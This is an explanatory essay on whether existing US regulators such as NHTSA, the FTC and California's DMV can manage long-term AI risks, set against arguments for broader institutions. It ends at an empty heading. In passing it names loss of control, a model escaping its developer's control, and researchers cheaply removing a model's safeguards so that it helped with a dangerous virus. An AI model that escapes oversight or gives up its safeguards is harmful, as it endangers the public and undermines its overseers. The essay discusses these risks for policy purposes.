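# Whether Existing Regulatory Agencies Can Handle Long-Term AI Risks

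## What regulators do and what counts as a long-term AI risk

A regulatory agency is a government body that oversees a field or a kind of conduct, using powers granted by a legislature. In the United States, different agencies oversee road vehicles, aircraft, medicines, banks, workplaces and trade. Companies in all these fields now use artificial intelligence (AI), so the agencies already encounter it in their ordinary work. Policy researchers disagree about whether these agencies can also handle the risks that AI may bring later, when the systems are more capable and do far more of society's work, or whether those risks require new institutions.

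### Where an agency's powers come from

A legislature passes a law, called a statute, that gives an agency a task and certain powers to carry it out. The agency may act only within those powers, which are called its statutory authority. The Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, gives technical expertise as perhaps the main reason Congress delegates to agencies. Congress sets up a programme and specialists work out the details. Their rules can be as binding as a statute, and a federal appeals court wrote in 1987 that an agency making such rules "stands in the place of Congress and makes law".

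To make a rule, an agency first publishes the proposal and its legal authority in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. Anyone may comment, typically for at least 30 days. The agency reviews the comments, changes the text if it sees reason to, and publishes the final rule with its responses. The rule normally takes effect at least 30 days later. A White House office reviews significant rules before publication, and the agency must show that the benefits justify the costs if a rule would have large economic effects. An agency may skip notice and comment if they would be impracticable, unnecessary or against the public interest.

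A court can strike down an agency's rule if the agency acted arbitrarily, ignored the required procedure, violated a constitutional right or exceeded its statutory authority. Congress can repeal the rule, widen or narrow the agency's powers, or forbid it to spend money on enforcement.

One car standard shows how slowly an agency can update its rules. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which oversees road vehicle safety, requires a car's throttle to return to idle when the driver lifts off the pedal. According to the National Academies' *The Safety Promise and Challenge of Automotive Electronics*, NHTSA proposed this standard in 1970 and adopted it in 1972, when throttles worked by cables and springs. The standard prescribes the result and leaves the design to the manufacturer, partly because federal rules are hard to amend. After manufacturers began to build electronic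 throttles, NHTSA asked for comments on an update in 1995, proposed one in 2002, withdrew it in 2004, and was still considering an update in 2011.

Besides making rules, an agency may have the power to inspect, investigate, seek fines and license, which means forbidding a product or activity until the agency has approved it. Few agencies hold all these powers over everything that matters to their task. NHTSA tests vehicles on the market at random, investigates defects and orders recalls, but it does not license drivers, design roads or enforce traffic laws. Yet in a survey of crashes from 2005 to 2007, reproduced by the National Academies, investigators attributed the critical event to the driver in about 95% of cases and to the vehicle in about 2%.

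### Sectors, conduct and timing

NHTSA is a sectoral regulator, an agency responsible for one field. A cross-sector regulator is responsible for one kind of conduct or technology across industries. The standard American example is the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair or deceptive business practices, so the same law covers false claims about mattresses and chatbots. According to the FTC's memo on its powers (2025), a practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that no benefit outweighs. The agency can demand documents, testimony and written answers, and it can order companies to supply information for a study even when it isn't planning a lawsuit. It must go to federal court to collect civil penalties. The statute excludes banks, federal credit unions and common carriers, among others, from the FTC's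 general power to investigate companies.

Agencies also differ in when they act. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve each new airliner design before the aircraft can carry passengers. The FAA's *How it Works* describes seven phases that end in certificates for the design and its production. According to the FAA, certifying a new type of aircraft takes five to nine years, and certifying a major change to an existing type usually takes three to five.

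Cars, by contrast, don't need government approval before they are sold. In 1971 a maker of tow-truck bodies complained that it had no record of the government's approval for the position of its lamps. NHTSA replied that it does not "approve" vehicles or equipment and that manufacturers certify their own products. NHTSA notes that if a safety defect comes to light after sale, the manufacturer must report it, and recall campaigns give owners a free repair or other remedy.

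Most agencies mix the two approaches. The FTC mainly pursues conduct that has already occurred, and it must have reason to believe that an unfair or deceptive practice is "prevalent" before it starts writing a rule against it. But companies must wait for its review before completing large mergers, and it can ask a court to stop a company that is about to break the law. Agencies can also restrict a licence after issuing it. On November 11, 2026, the California Department of Motor Vehicles changed the permit of Waymo, a driverless-taxi company, to bar its cars from freeways after several had driven into construction zones. The department found "an imminent hazard to public safety", as Potter reported in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. The ban remains until Waymo corrects the problems, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts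 Waymo Freeway Operations*.

The California regulators could move quickly because there was already a permit they could change. Congress has created no such permit for frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest capability reached so far. (A general-purpose model has many possible uses, most of them not decided when it was built.) In June 2026 the Commerce Department instead applied export controls to two models from the AI company Anthropic, which removed them from public access. The Center for American Progress, a progressive advocacy group, objects in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) that the president now controls the release of frontier models "without any explicit statutory authority from Congress". The group accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, but it wants Congress to set out the power in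 law, with limits and court review.

### What "long-term" means

Writers on AI use "long-term" for several things at once: how far off a harm is, how capable the AI would have to be, and how uncertain or large the harm is. *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (Prunkl and Whittlestone, 2020) proposes treating capabilities, impacts, certainty and extremity (size) as four separate scales. A problem can fall anywhere on each.

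They found that a single definition often used one criterion for near-term issues and another for long-term ones. A 2017 guide to AI policy, for example, defined near-term issues by date, as those society is "grappling with today", and long-term issues by capability, as those that arise only or mainly with much more advanced AI. Many problems fit neither description. For instance, present-day algorithms could entrench an injustice that lasts for generations.

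This confusion has led people to argue past each other. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni responded to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warnings about superhuman AI with a survey in which experts did not expect such AI soon. Two other researchers pointed out that Bostrom's argument did not depend on it arriving soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone think the real disagreement was over how tractable the problem is and how important it is to work on it now.

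They also observe that the most extreme harms tend to be the most speculative. The AI researcher Andrew Ng compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. This is a practical matter for an agency as well as a philosophical one, because a practice that nobody has yet adopted cannot be "prevalent", however bad it would be.

Distance in time is probably the least helpful way for a regulator to define long-term risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by more than 100 independent experts, notes that leading general-purpose systems pass professional licensing exams in law and medicine, which they could not reliably do three years earlier. The FAA takes longer than that to certify a new aircraft. The University of Cambridge's *Why the AI impacts ecosystem must move beyond ‘near-term’ and ‘long-term’* recommends looking 5 to 15 years ahead, which is close enough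 to reason from current trends and early enough that the effects are not yet hard to change. For the dispute over agencies, it is more useful to call a risk long-term if its serious form depends on AI that is more capable, or much more widely used, than it is now, even if that risk may arrive soon.

### Three kinds of future risk

A more capable model can create a new danger. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. Another such danger is loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it.

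Other risks could come from more of the automation already under way, without any new capability. *AI Challenges for Society and Ethics* (2022) cites a system that Amazon developed to rank job candidates, which marked down applicants whose CVs showed they were women. Such a fault in one company's system harms that company's applicants, but if most employers used the same system, a woman rejected by one could be rejected by most of the others for the same reason.

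Power or income can also shift slowly, without an accident or a wrongdoer. AI may move earnings from workers to the owners of capital, such as shareholders in the firms that build or use it. It may also favour already large companies. *AI Challenges for Society and Ethics* describes a loop in which the firms with the most data, computing power and research talent build the best products, gain market share, and then collect even more of all three. It is unclear how far income will shift. Studies of Denmark and the United States cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no effect on total employment, but other research found that employment in AI-exposed jobs in the United States had declined for younger workers.

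The same report sorts risks by how the harm comes about. In misuse, someone deliberately uses AI to cause harm. In a malfunction, the system fails or behaves in unexpected and harmful ways. Systemic risks come from widespread deployment across society and the economy. These categories can overlap, and they do not correspond one to one with the three kinds of future risk.

| Future risk | Example | Category in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* |
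|---|---|---|
| New danger from a more capable model | Help with a biological weapon; loss of control | Misuse for the weapon; malfunction for loss of control |
| Present harm made larger by automation | Biased hiring software that most employers use | Malfunction in one system; systemic once use is widespread |
| Slow shift of power or income | Earnings moving from workers to owners of capital | Systemic |

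The hiring example changes category because more employers adopt the software, even though the software itself stays the same. The European Union's AI Act uses "systemic" differently, for risks of large-scale harm from general-purpose models. A weapons risk could count as systemic under the Act, while the report classifies it as misuse.

### A highly automated economy

In a highly automated economy, AI systems make or carry out most routine decisions and do much of the skilled work. *AI Challenges for Society and Ethics* considers a stronger version, in which it becomes possible and desirable to automate a majority of the tasks in the economy, "from managing critical infrastructure to running corporations". Many ordinary systems, each doing part of the work, could bring about either version without a single superhuman machine.

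An economy would become highly automated if people handed over decisions themselves, for instance to AI agents, which carry out tasks with little step-by-step human direction. Wide use of AI is a much weaker condition. By mid-2025, 46% of US workers used general-purpose AI, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, but someone who asks a chatbot to draft a letter still decides whether to send it. The report also cites an estimate that around 60% of jobs in advanced economies are highly exposed to AI, which includes jobs in which AI would assist the worker.

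### The two positions

The existing-agency view holds that current regulators can handle AI risks as they appear, with their present powers or modest extensions of them. It draws on the record of fields such as aviation, medicine and finance. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that these fields developed standards, regulatory institutions and procedures for managing their hazards.

According to the broader-institutions objection, current regulators are not enough because widespread automation would worsen present harms in ways that cross or fall outside their responsibilities. Its proponents conclude that governments need to plan institutions more broadly, and to start before the harms are large. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) criticizes AI regulation in general on related grounds, for treating risks as attributes of particular systems and their effects as fairly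 local.

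## The case for relying on existing agencies

In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested to a US Senate subcommittee that the country needed a central AI regulator. Another witness, Christina Montgomery of IBM, disagreed. A week later, in an article in The Hill, *Why a single AI regulator just won't work*, she urged Congress to focus instead on "making every agency an AI agency". Economists, lawyers and policy researchers have made similar arguments, and in March 2026 the White House reached much the same conclusion. Most of them were debating whether to create a new agency soon and said less about a much more automated economy, so applying their argument to long-term risks requires extending it.

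### Harm happens where AI is used

On this view, a model sitting on a server hurts nobody until someone uses it, for instance to run a train or turn down a loan. Montgomery writes that AI's risk "occurs at the point where it touches people", and she wants Congress to regulate particular uses of AI instead of the technology. A 2023 essay for the Federalist Society, a conservative and libertarian legal group, points out that AI in policing carries quite different risks from AI in music. The International Center for Law & Economics' *AI Regulation Needs a Light Touch* gives the example of a property developer who uses AI to screen out buyers by race or another protected characteristic. The centre argues that the law should focus on the property developer's conduct, whatever tool was used.

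Most of these uses already have a regulator. Jack Corrigan and Owen Daniels illustrate this with aircraft in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Don't Reinvent the Wheel to Govern AI*, written before the 2024 US election. The FAA must by law set minimum safety standards for aircraft, engines, propellers and appliances, whether or not there is AI on board. In a longer study of aviation, they found the FAA's powers flexible enough to cover AI in aircraft systems and air traffic control. They expect most other agencies to find their own powers similarly flexible. But the FAA is a favourable example because it approves aircraft designs in advance, while an agency that mainly acts after something has gone wrong has less power to prevent harm.

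Federal officials made a similar claim about the law in April 2023. At a press conference with several other agencies, Lina Khan, then chair of the FTC, said, "There is no AI exception to the laws on the books." Khan considered the FTC "well equipped" to handle competition problems such as collusion and monopolization. *A Digital Regulator Must Be Empowered to Address AI Issues* (MacCarthy, 2023) also reports a speech in which another FTC commissioner, Alvaro Bedoya, noted that AI companies must already obey the laws on unfair and deceptive practices and on discrimination in credit, employment and housing. Both were correcting the impression that AI was unregulated, which is more modest than claiming that existing law covers every harm AI might cause.

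A regulator also has to understand the industry it regulates. Montgomery writes that the Federal Railroad Administration knows how railways work and a new AI agency would not. Corrigan and Daniels think it is easier to teach specialists in many fields how AI works than to teach AI experts the details of every industry. The Federalist Society authors accept that collecting technical knowledge of AI in one place may have some advantage. But deciding whether and how to regulate a particular use takes policy knowledge, which in their view dozens of agencies already have.

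### Acting at once, and learning from experience

Corrigan and Daniels claim that using existing powers has benefits "at least in the short term", and they list speed first. Agencies could start work while a divided Congress argued about a comprehensive AI law.

Corrigan and Daniels also thought relying on existing agencies was more practical given the state of the courts. In 2024 the Supreme Court overturned the Chevron doctrine, under which judges generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Corrigan and Daniels would rather agencies not spend limited resources building a new regulatory process that opponents might challenge in court. However, the ruling also makes their approach riskier, because an agency that reads an old statute to cover AI can no longer count on a judge to defer to that reading.

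Many defenders would also rather write new rules after a harm has appeared. In his 2023 column *New laws to regulate AI would be premature*, the economist Tyler Cowen argued that nobody yet knew what people would find AI most useful for, and that market experiments teach the most at that stage. He thought it unrealistic to expect officials, few of whom know much about AI, to work out the answers in advance. He opposed making developers prove a model harmless before releasing it, because its future uses are hard to predict and some harms would be the users' fault. Meanwhile, he wanted agencies to reconsider their rules field by field. For example, existing health regulators already have a say if an AI gives medical advice, and they may need to tighten some rules and relax others.

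NHTSA's throttle standard gives this argument some support, because the agency wrote it before the technology settled. But NHTSA's long delay in updating the standard shows that agencies may not revise their rules once they know more.

The University of Florida's *Regulating AI systems* (2026) finds a reason for optimism in the history of earlier automated systems, from which it considers AI different "in degree, but not in kind". The US tax authority began using computers to choose which returns to audit in 1962, and the FICO credit score, which an algorithm produces, appeared in 1989. Credit scoring is a mixed example, though. In 2023, more than thirty years after the FICO score appeared, Alex Engler noted in Brookings' *A comprehensive and distributed approach to AI regulation* that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a law against discrimination in lending, still technically excluded the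 companies that sell algorithmic credit scores.

### The case against a single AI agency

Companies use AI in every industry, so an agency responsible for all of it would regulate the whole economy. The Federalist Society paper calls such an agency a "shadow legislator" that would replace Congress and parts of dozens of other agencies. It also notes that the United States has never had a regulator for computers or software in general. Montgomery adds that a new agency would take years to create and then face the same shortages of money and staff as existing ones.

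Engler's objection to a central AI agency is more practical. In hiring, software may rank the applicants before a manager chooses among them. If one agency regulated the software and another the manager, their responsibilities would constantly overlap, because the two parts of the decision are inseparable. Engler also expects that as companies automated more decisions, the central agency's workload would grow and the older agencies' would shrink. This is one of the few arguments for existing agencies that becomes stronger in a highly automated economy. However, he accepts that a new agency is worth considering for data privacy and online platforms.

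Another concern is regulatory capture, in which an agency serves the companies it regulates instead of the public. Large companies can gain from strict rules. If developers need lawyers and auditors to get a licence, a company with thousands of staff can absorb the cost more easily than a start-up. The International Center for Law & Economics therefore finds it unsurprising that OpenAI's chief executive favoured a strong central regulator. The Federalist Society paper raises the concern that today's leading companies would help write the first rules, which would particularly disadvantage open-source developers.

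The motives of those who favour existing agencies deserve the same suspicion. Montgomery wrote that corporate self-interest did not explain her position, but rules on the uses of AI fall largely on the companies that use it, and IBM sells AI to such companies. The capture argument, meant to favour existing agencies, also counts against many of them. According to the Federalist Society authors, regulators that write rules for a single industry run the highest risk of capture, partly because agency and industry both want to avoid disruption, and many sectoral regulators fit that description.

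Supporters of existing agencies mainly object that industry would capture a new AI agency and that the agency would have to regulate the whole economy, but these objections apply to different designs. An agency for AI in every field would regulate banks, hospitals, film studios and many others, so no single industry could easily capture it. An agency for a handful of frontier developers would be easier to capture, but it wouldn't regulate the whole economy.

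### Three versions of the view

Defenders of existing agencies disagree about how much has to change. Some think present powers are enough, or nearly so. The International Center for Law & Economics writes that present laws and agencies have "enormous authority" to find and punish people who misuse AI. The US has often taken this approach. Brookings' *The EU and US diverge on AI regulation* describes many federal agencies as adapting to AI without new legal powers. Corrigan and Daniels mostly agree, but they want agencies to hire more technical staff and rework their testing procedures. They also expect that Congress will have to fill some gaps.

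The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, released on March 20, 2026, takes a similar position: "Congress should not create any new federal rulemaking body to regulate AI". It recommends relying instead on existing agencies with expertise in their fields and on industry-led standards. The R Street Institute's *White House AI Legislative Vision Stresses Need for a Pro-Innovation National Framework* welcomed this recommendation. The framework is not binding, and it asks Congress for new laws on some subjects, such as children's online safety.

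The framework would also take some power away from existing regulators. States could not regulate AI development or penalize a developer when someone else used its model unlawfully. *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, points out that this implies a role for the federal government but leaves open when or how Congress would fill it.

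Engler wants to extend the agencies' powers. He gives the example of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the laws against job discrimination but cannot directly enforce them against a company that develops and sells discriminatory hiring software. Engler would give the EEOC and other agencies the power to issue administrative subpoenas, which are orders to hand over evidence, for any software that significantly affects matters under their authority. The agencies could demand data, code, models and documents from companies that build or use the software.

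He would also let an agency designate a type of software as critical and write rules for it. The agency would have to show three things:

- The software can put at risk people's access to health care, economic opportunities or essential services.
- It affects many people. Engler suggests a threshold of perhaps 500,000 US residents, or alternatively more than 25% of a particular group, such as the members of one occupation.
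- It makes decisions, or affects processes, that the agency already regulates.

Software that ranks CVs could qualify. If the EEOC noticed that many employers were using it, the agency could subpoena the code and data from several vendors and study the effect on applicants across the market. It could then propose rules, such as requiring that the software pass accuracy tests, that applicants be told about it, or that they be able to ask for a human review instead. Once the rules were in force, the EEOC could use further subpoenas to check compliance and take violators to court.

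Engler adds up the people affected by all products of the same type, so the agency could act even if no single vendor reached the threshold. That would help with aggregate harm, which arises from many decisions even where each looks acceptable alone, but only if the harm falls within one agency's responsibilities.

Engler acknowledges weaknesses in his plan. He cites a 2009 government study of 16 rules, which took an average of four years to complete. Agencies would still need more staff, and their rules would be "inherently retroactive" because new types of software would spread before an agency could designate them. Cowen regards a similar delay as an advantage. Engler would rather update all the civil rights and consumer protection laws, but doubts that this is politically feasible. His proposal is also limited to commercial software used in important decisions about people. It generally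 leaves out physical products and free open-source software, and he did not design it for dangers such as a model that helps someone make a weapon.

In *Congress Should Regulate Artificial Intelligence*, MacCarthy (2023) wanted Congress to put Engler's idea at the top of its agenda. But he warned that AI can also worsen harms that existing laws don't address, such as privacy invasions and manipulation in political campaigns. Giving an agency better tools doesn't help if no law forbids the harm. He proposed laws against those harms that would still leave the models themselves unregulated.

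Montgomery would add a central unit, an AI Center of Competence, to bring in outside experts, advise agencies and keep them up to date. The center could pool technical knowledge without becoming an economy-wide regulator. But because it could only advise, it could not make either of two agencies act if each thought a problem belonged to the other. Montgomery also wants more money for expertise, and a national law that makes companies disclose when AI influences important decisions about people. Making every agency an AI agency would therefore take a good deal of new legislation. Britain, which also relies on existing regulators, has given them common principles to consider.

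### What defenders have said about future risks

Few of these authors discuss long-term risks in any detail, and some don't mention them.

| Who | How much should change | On future risks |
|---|---|---|
| Corrigan and Daniels, Council on Foreign Relations | Use present powers first, then fill gaps | Risks will grow as more organisations adopt AI |
| Khan and Bedoya, as reported by MacCarthy | Apply existing law to AI | They discuss present law and conduct |
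| Engler, Brookings | Give agencies subpoenas and rulemaking powers | "Extant and future risks" of software used in decisions about people |
| Montgomery, The Hill | Use existing powers, add expertise, a central advisory unit and a disclosure law | Rules should "evolve as AI evolves"; no particular risk named |
| Cowen | Reform the rules field by field | General AI rules may make sense once the risks are better known |
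| International Center for Law & Economics | Use existing laws and agencies | Rejects policy based on speculative threats, including existential ones |
| Federalist Society authors | Add to existing agencies where gaps remain | Mention "so-called existential risks" in passing |
| White House | Create no new AI rulemaking body | Security agencies should understand frontier models and plan for "potential concerns" |
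| R Street Institute | Supports the White House position | None |

None of them argues in detail that present agencies could handle AI-assisted weapons or a loss of control over AI. CSET says frontier risks are "not a major focus" of the White House framework. Cowen objects mainly to creating broader institutions before people understand the risks, so his view is compatible with creating them later.

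### California's freeway restriction

California's action against Waymo in November 2026 is one of the best examples for those who favour relying on existing agencies. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles identified a hazard and restricted the company within a week, before anyone was hurt, but it had only recently gained the power to do so.

California's DMV adopted its first rules for driverless cars in 2018. If a company broke them, the department could only suspend or revoke its permit. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) describes how the DMV dealt with Cruise, a driverless-taxi company funded by General Motors. In August 2023, Cruise's cars blocked emergency responders, and one collided with a fire engine. The DMV didn't want to take every car off the road, so it arranged for Cruise to halve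 its fleet voluntarily. In October, a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian 20 feet after another driver knocked the person into its path. The DMV then revoked the permit, amid claims that Cruise had misrepresented the crash.

The department drafted new rules in August 2024 and adopted them on April 28, 2026. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) lists limits on fleet size, location, speed and weather among the new enforcement tools. Under the California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, the department can also immediately bar a company from a type of road if it finds an "imminent hazard". The company may request a hearing, which must take place within 21 days, but the restriction stays in force meanwhile.

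In May 2026, Waymo's cars drove into construction zones on freeways, and the company suspended freeway rides nationwide and changed its software. Its June federal recall report described more than a dozen such incidents, as Potter notes. Waymo returned to freeways in late July, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). On November 5, three of its cars entered a closed construction area on a freeway near San Francisco. The next day, a driver filmed another Waymo car trying to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic, as Paoletto reported in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026).

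The DMV restricted Waymo's permits on November 11, almost certainly under the rules it had adopted that April, since its statement used the words "imminent hazard". Waymo replied that the construction-zone incident had involved no collisions or injuries, and its own figures show 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers have. The DMV gave more weight to the repeated incidents and the failure of earlier corrections. The restriction was narrow, allowing Waymo to continue on ordinary streets and to return to freeways once it had shown that its cars recognized construction zones and emergency vehicles. The company also stopped driverless freeway rides in other states, where the DMV has no authority.

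Several things made this easy. Waymo needed a permit to operate, and under the new rules a company must first complete 50,000 miles of testing at each stage and document the safety of its vehicles. Police and other drivers could see what went wrong, and no statistical study was needed to show that a car shouldn't enter a closed construction site. The same company also ran the cars and held the permits. Hiring software is much harder to police. A rejected applicant may never learn that software was involved, the employer may have bought it from another company, and neither company needs a permit for it.

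Even with driverless cars, regulators missed problems. The California State Assembly paper notes that the DMV learned of cars stalled in traffic only from social media and news reports, until the new rules required companies to report them. Responsibility is also divided. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) explains that the California Public Utilities Commission has separate requirements for driverless taxis. In August 2023 the commission allowed Cruise to run a paid service around the clock, days before the incidents that led the DMV to seek a smaller fleet.

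The Cruise case therefore supports Engler's position better than the claim that present powers are enough. The DMV did not gain the power to restrict a company without suspending it until 32 months after Cruise's incidents in August 2023. The DMV is also a state agency, and it applied rules written specifically for automated vehicles. In its framework, the White House asks Congress to override state AI laws that impose "undue burdens", but it doesn't say whether rules like these would count.

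### From present uses to later risks

Some future risks will resemble the Waymo case. If driverless lorries start entering construction zones in 2030, the DMV will face much the same problem, and its new rules already cover lorries. For other risks, the defenders' argument needs further assumptions.

The case for relying on existing agencies assumes that the harm will arise in a use that some agency oversees. A model that can help someone make a biological weapon is dangerous even if its developer never sells it to a hospital or an airline, because someone could steal it. *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Arbel, Tokson and Lin, 2024) describes growing interest among policymakers in regulating AI as a technology as well as in particular applications. Defenders of existing agencies can reply that old powers sometimes cover more than expected, as with the June 2026 export controls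 on Anthropic's models.

Agencies' experience of their industries may also matter less for general-purpose models. A regulator needs to know about railways to judge whether an automated train is safe, but that experience would help much less in judging whether a general-purpose model could escape its developer's control, which requires knowledge of models.

Learning from experience works only if the early harms are small enough to recover from. Waymo's first correction failed, and the DMV could demand a second because nobody had died. Regulators can learn a lot from frequent, minor failures, but they learn little about a disaster before it happens, and by then it may be too late. The International Center for Law & Economics avoids this problem by treating such disasters as speculation, but several developers took the weapons risk seriously enough to add safeguards in 2025.

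Agencies would also have to gain new powers about as fast as the risks grow. California took 32 months to close one regulatory gap for a product it already licensed. Some writers expect AI to spread slowly enough that such delays won't matter. But Corrigan and Daniels wrote in 2024 that the government would need to act quickly to stay ahead.

Finally, the agencies' separate responsibilities would together have to cover the whole problem. If AI gradually moves earnings from workers to shareholders, each agency could do its job well and find nothing to correct, because every employer may still be obeying labour law and every merger may pass review.

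## The objection that existing agencies are not enough

Most people who make the broader-institutions objection accept that agencies can deal with many harms within their own fields. They doubt that separate agencies, however competent, can together protect against harms that spread across fields. None of them sets out the whole argument, but their reasons can be combined into one with five steps.

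| Step | Kind of claim | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. AI already causes harms that regulators only partly correct | Empirical | Evidence that the harms are small, or that regulators do correct them |
| 2. Automation will make automated decisions more numerous, faster and more dependent on one another | Empirical, about the future | Slow adoption, or people keeping the important decisions for themselves |
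| 3. Much of the resulting harm will be aggregate, and no single agency will have responsibility for it | Partly empirical, partly legal | A statute that already gives an agency that responsibility |
| 4. Giving each agency more duties will not make anyone responsible for the whole | Legal and political | Agencies that share information and act together without a central body |
| 5. Society therefore needs a plan for its institutions as well as a list of regulators | Political | A judgement that planning would cost more than the harm it prevents |

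Someone could accept the first four steps and still reject the fifth, which depends on how much people value preventing these harms and what they would give up to do it. Defenders of existing agencies also accept parts of the argument. Engler, for instance, agrees that regulators lack tools they need to address present harms, so he wants to give them subpoena power.

### From social media to more advanced AI

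In Brookings' *Why we need a new agency to regulate advanced artificial intelligence* (2021), the economist Anton Korinek used social media as his example. Facebook's recommendation system predicts which posts each user is most likely to engage with, and Korinek argued that it did this very effectively but at the expense of other things people value. He cited Frances Haugen, a former employee, who said the company knew from its own research that Instagram use was associated with serious body-image problems among teenage girls and did too little about them. In 2018 the company tried to encourage "meaningful social interaction" but ended up promoting more outrage.

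Korinek distinguishes direct control problems from social control problems. A company has a direct control problem when its AI doesn't do what the company wants. In March 2021, for example, Mark Zuckerberg set out to promote COVID-19 vaccines on Facebook, but misinformation about them spread there instead. Society has a social control problem when the AI does what the company wants but harms other people. Better engineering helps with direct control but can make the social problem worse. For example, a system that pursues engagement more effectively also produces more harmful side effects.

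Korinek concludes that if society can't manage the AI it has now, it has little hope of managing far more capable systems. He finds that American regulation left gaps and relied too much on correcting harms afterwards, which can't undo deaths in a riot that a platform encouraged.

The example of social media supports the first step of the argument better than the later ones. No agency was responsible for checking how recommendation systems affect teenagers' mental health, but Congress could have given that task to the FTC without creating a new body. The size of some of the harms is also disputed. In *Anticipatory AI Ethics*, the philosopher Seth Lazar (2025) recalls predictions that algorithms would inevitably trap people in echo chambers and that targeted advertising would control their behaviour. Research has since found that such advertising has modest effects, if any.

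### Harms that nobody is in a position to challenge

A regulator or court often acts only after someone has complained. In *Beyond the individual* (2021), the legal scholar Nathalie Smuha explains why relying on complaints fails for some of the harms AI can cause. If a biased facial recognition system leads to discrimination against a person of colour, that person suffers an individual harm. The harms to everyone treated this way add up to a collective harm. But people the system never scans also have an interest in living in a society that treats its citizens equally, and Smuha calls damage to that interest a societal harm.

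She argues that EU law relied mainly on individuals to challenge harmful uses of AI, and that three problems discourage them:

- **Knowledge gap:** people may not know that an AI system harmed them, or may be unable to prove it.
- **Threshold:** each person's loss may be too small to justify the cost of a challenge.
- **Egocentrism:** people may consent to a practice because they gain from it, although it also harms others.

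Smuha compares this with environmental damage, which often injures no particular person in a way a court would recognize. The EU created legal procedures to protect the environment anyway. The comparison shows that legislators can protect a shared interest once they decide to. It helps less in deciding what to measure, because an inspector can sample a polluted river but has no equally simple test for equality or trust in the courts.

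Noam Kolt (2024), in *Algorithmic Black Swans*, adds an economic reason. Suppose an AI tool helps programmers write software but leaves security flaws in it. The people who later use that software suffer most, although they never used the tool and may be unable to trace the flaws to the tool's developer. Each may lose only a little while the total loss is very large. Since the developer bears only a fraction of that loss, it has little reason to prevent the harm, much as a factory has little reason to limit its carbon emissions.

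Kolt's title borrows the term "black swan", which means an extreme event that is hard to predict but easy to explain afterwards. He also applies it to slower damage, such as the erosion of democratic institutions. In his view, American and European proposals mostly addressed immediate risks to individuals. For instance, the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights states all five of its principles in terms of what "you" should receive. Kolt was discussing drafts of the EU's AI Act. The final Act includes a category of systemic risk, which at least partly answers his criticism.

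Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium) still sees a gap. Its *Collective Societal Risks* (2026) concerns lawful systems that rank, recommend and nudge. Over time, these can change how whole populations behave and which companies reach customers, without any illegal act or clear injury to one person that would prompt a regulator to step in. The board also blames fragmented responsibilities. Even so, it proposes no new legislation and asks for better enforcement, better access to data and fuller use of existing EU laws. It accepts most of the third step but does not go on to the fifth.

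### Who is responsible for the whole

Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, agrees with Khan that existing laws contain no exception for AI. But in Brookings' *Artificial intelligence is another reason for a new digital agency* (2023), he points out that Congress wrote those laws for an industrial economy and passed the FTC's main statute in 1914. He accepts that agencies will handle particular effects in their own sectors, but denies that their separate decisions will form a national policy.

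The age of the statute is weak evidence for Wheeler's argument, since its general wording lets the FTC apply it to chatbots. The lack of a single policy is also not harmful in itself. Wheeler would need to show a case in which every agency does its job and the result is still bad.

Korinek imagines a social network that shows gloomy posts to stockbrokers. Share prices fall with their mood, and the company profits in a way that the rules on market manipulation don't cover. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) understands markets but has less reason to understand recommendation systems, so Korinek would have a new AI body investigate alongside the SEC. He would leave a crash involving a driverless car to NHTSA, with the new body only advising. His test is whether AI has effects in a field that no agency covers or that span several agencies' fields.

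Congress could also deal with the stockbroker case by amending securities law. A harder case would be a person who is refused a job, a loan and a flat because of faulty data. Different agencies might each examine one refusal and find it too minor to pursue. Arbel and colleagues expect biases to compound in this way as AI spreads into more parts of society.

They also reply directly to IBM's advice that Congress should regulate only the uses of AI, which they call a "grave mistake" to follow. They give four reasons for regulating the technology as well:

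- Some risks arise wherever a system operates. A system that sorts people using historical data, for example, tends to repeat past discrimination in any industry.
- Passing a separate law for each risk would be slow and costly, and could leave obvious gaps.
- Developers can't ensure that people use a general-purpose model as intended. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology spent about $200 to remove the safeguards from a model made by Meta. It had refused to help someone obtain the 1918 influenza virus, and afterwards it complied.
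- New harms will appear that regulators did not foresee, and a general review of AI systems might catch some of them.

The third reason is the most persuasive, because an agency that oversees hospitals or airlines can't recall a model that thousands of people have copied. The fourth is overstated, because reviewers must still decide what to test for and can overlook a harm that nobody has thought of.

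Approving each model would also do little about aggregate harm. Most employers could still adopt the same approved model and share its errors, and a safe model could still put many people out of work. Arbel and colleagues would also keep rules for particular uses, but neither those rules nor model approval would make anyone responsible for the combined effect.

### A plan based on democratic values

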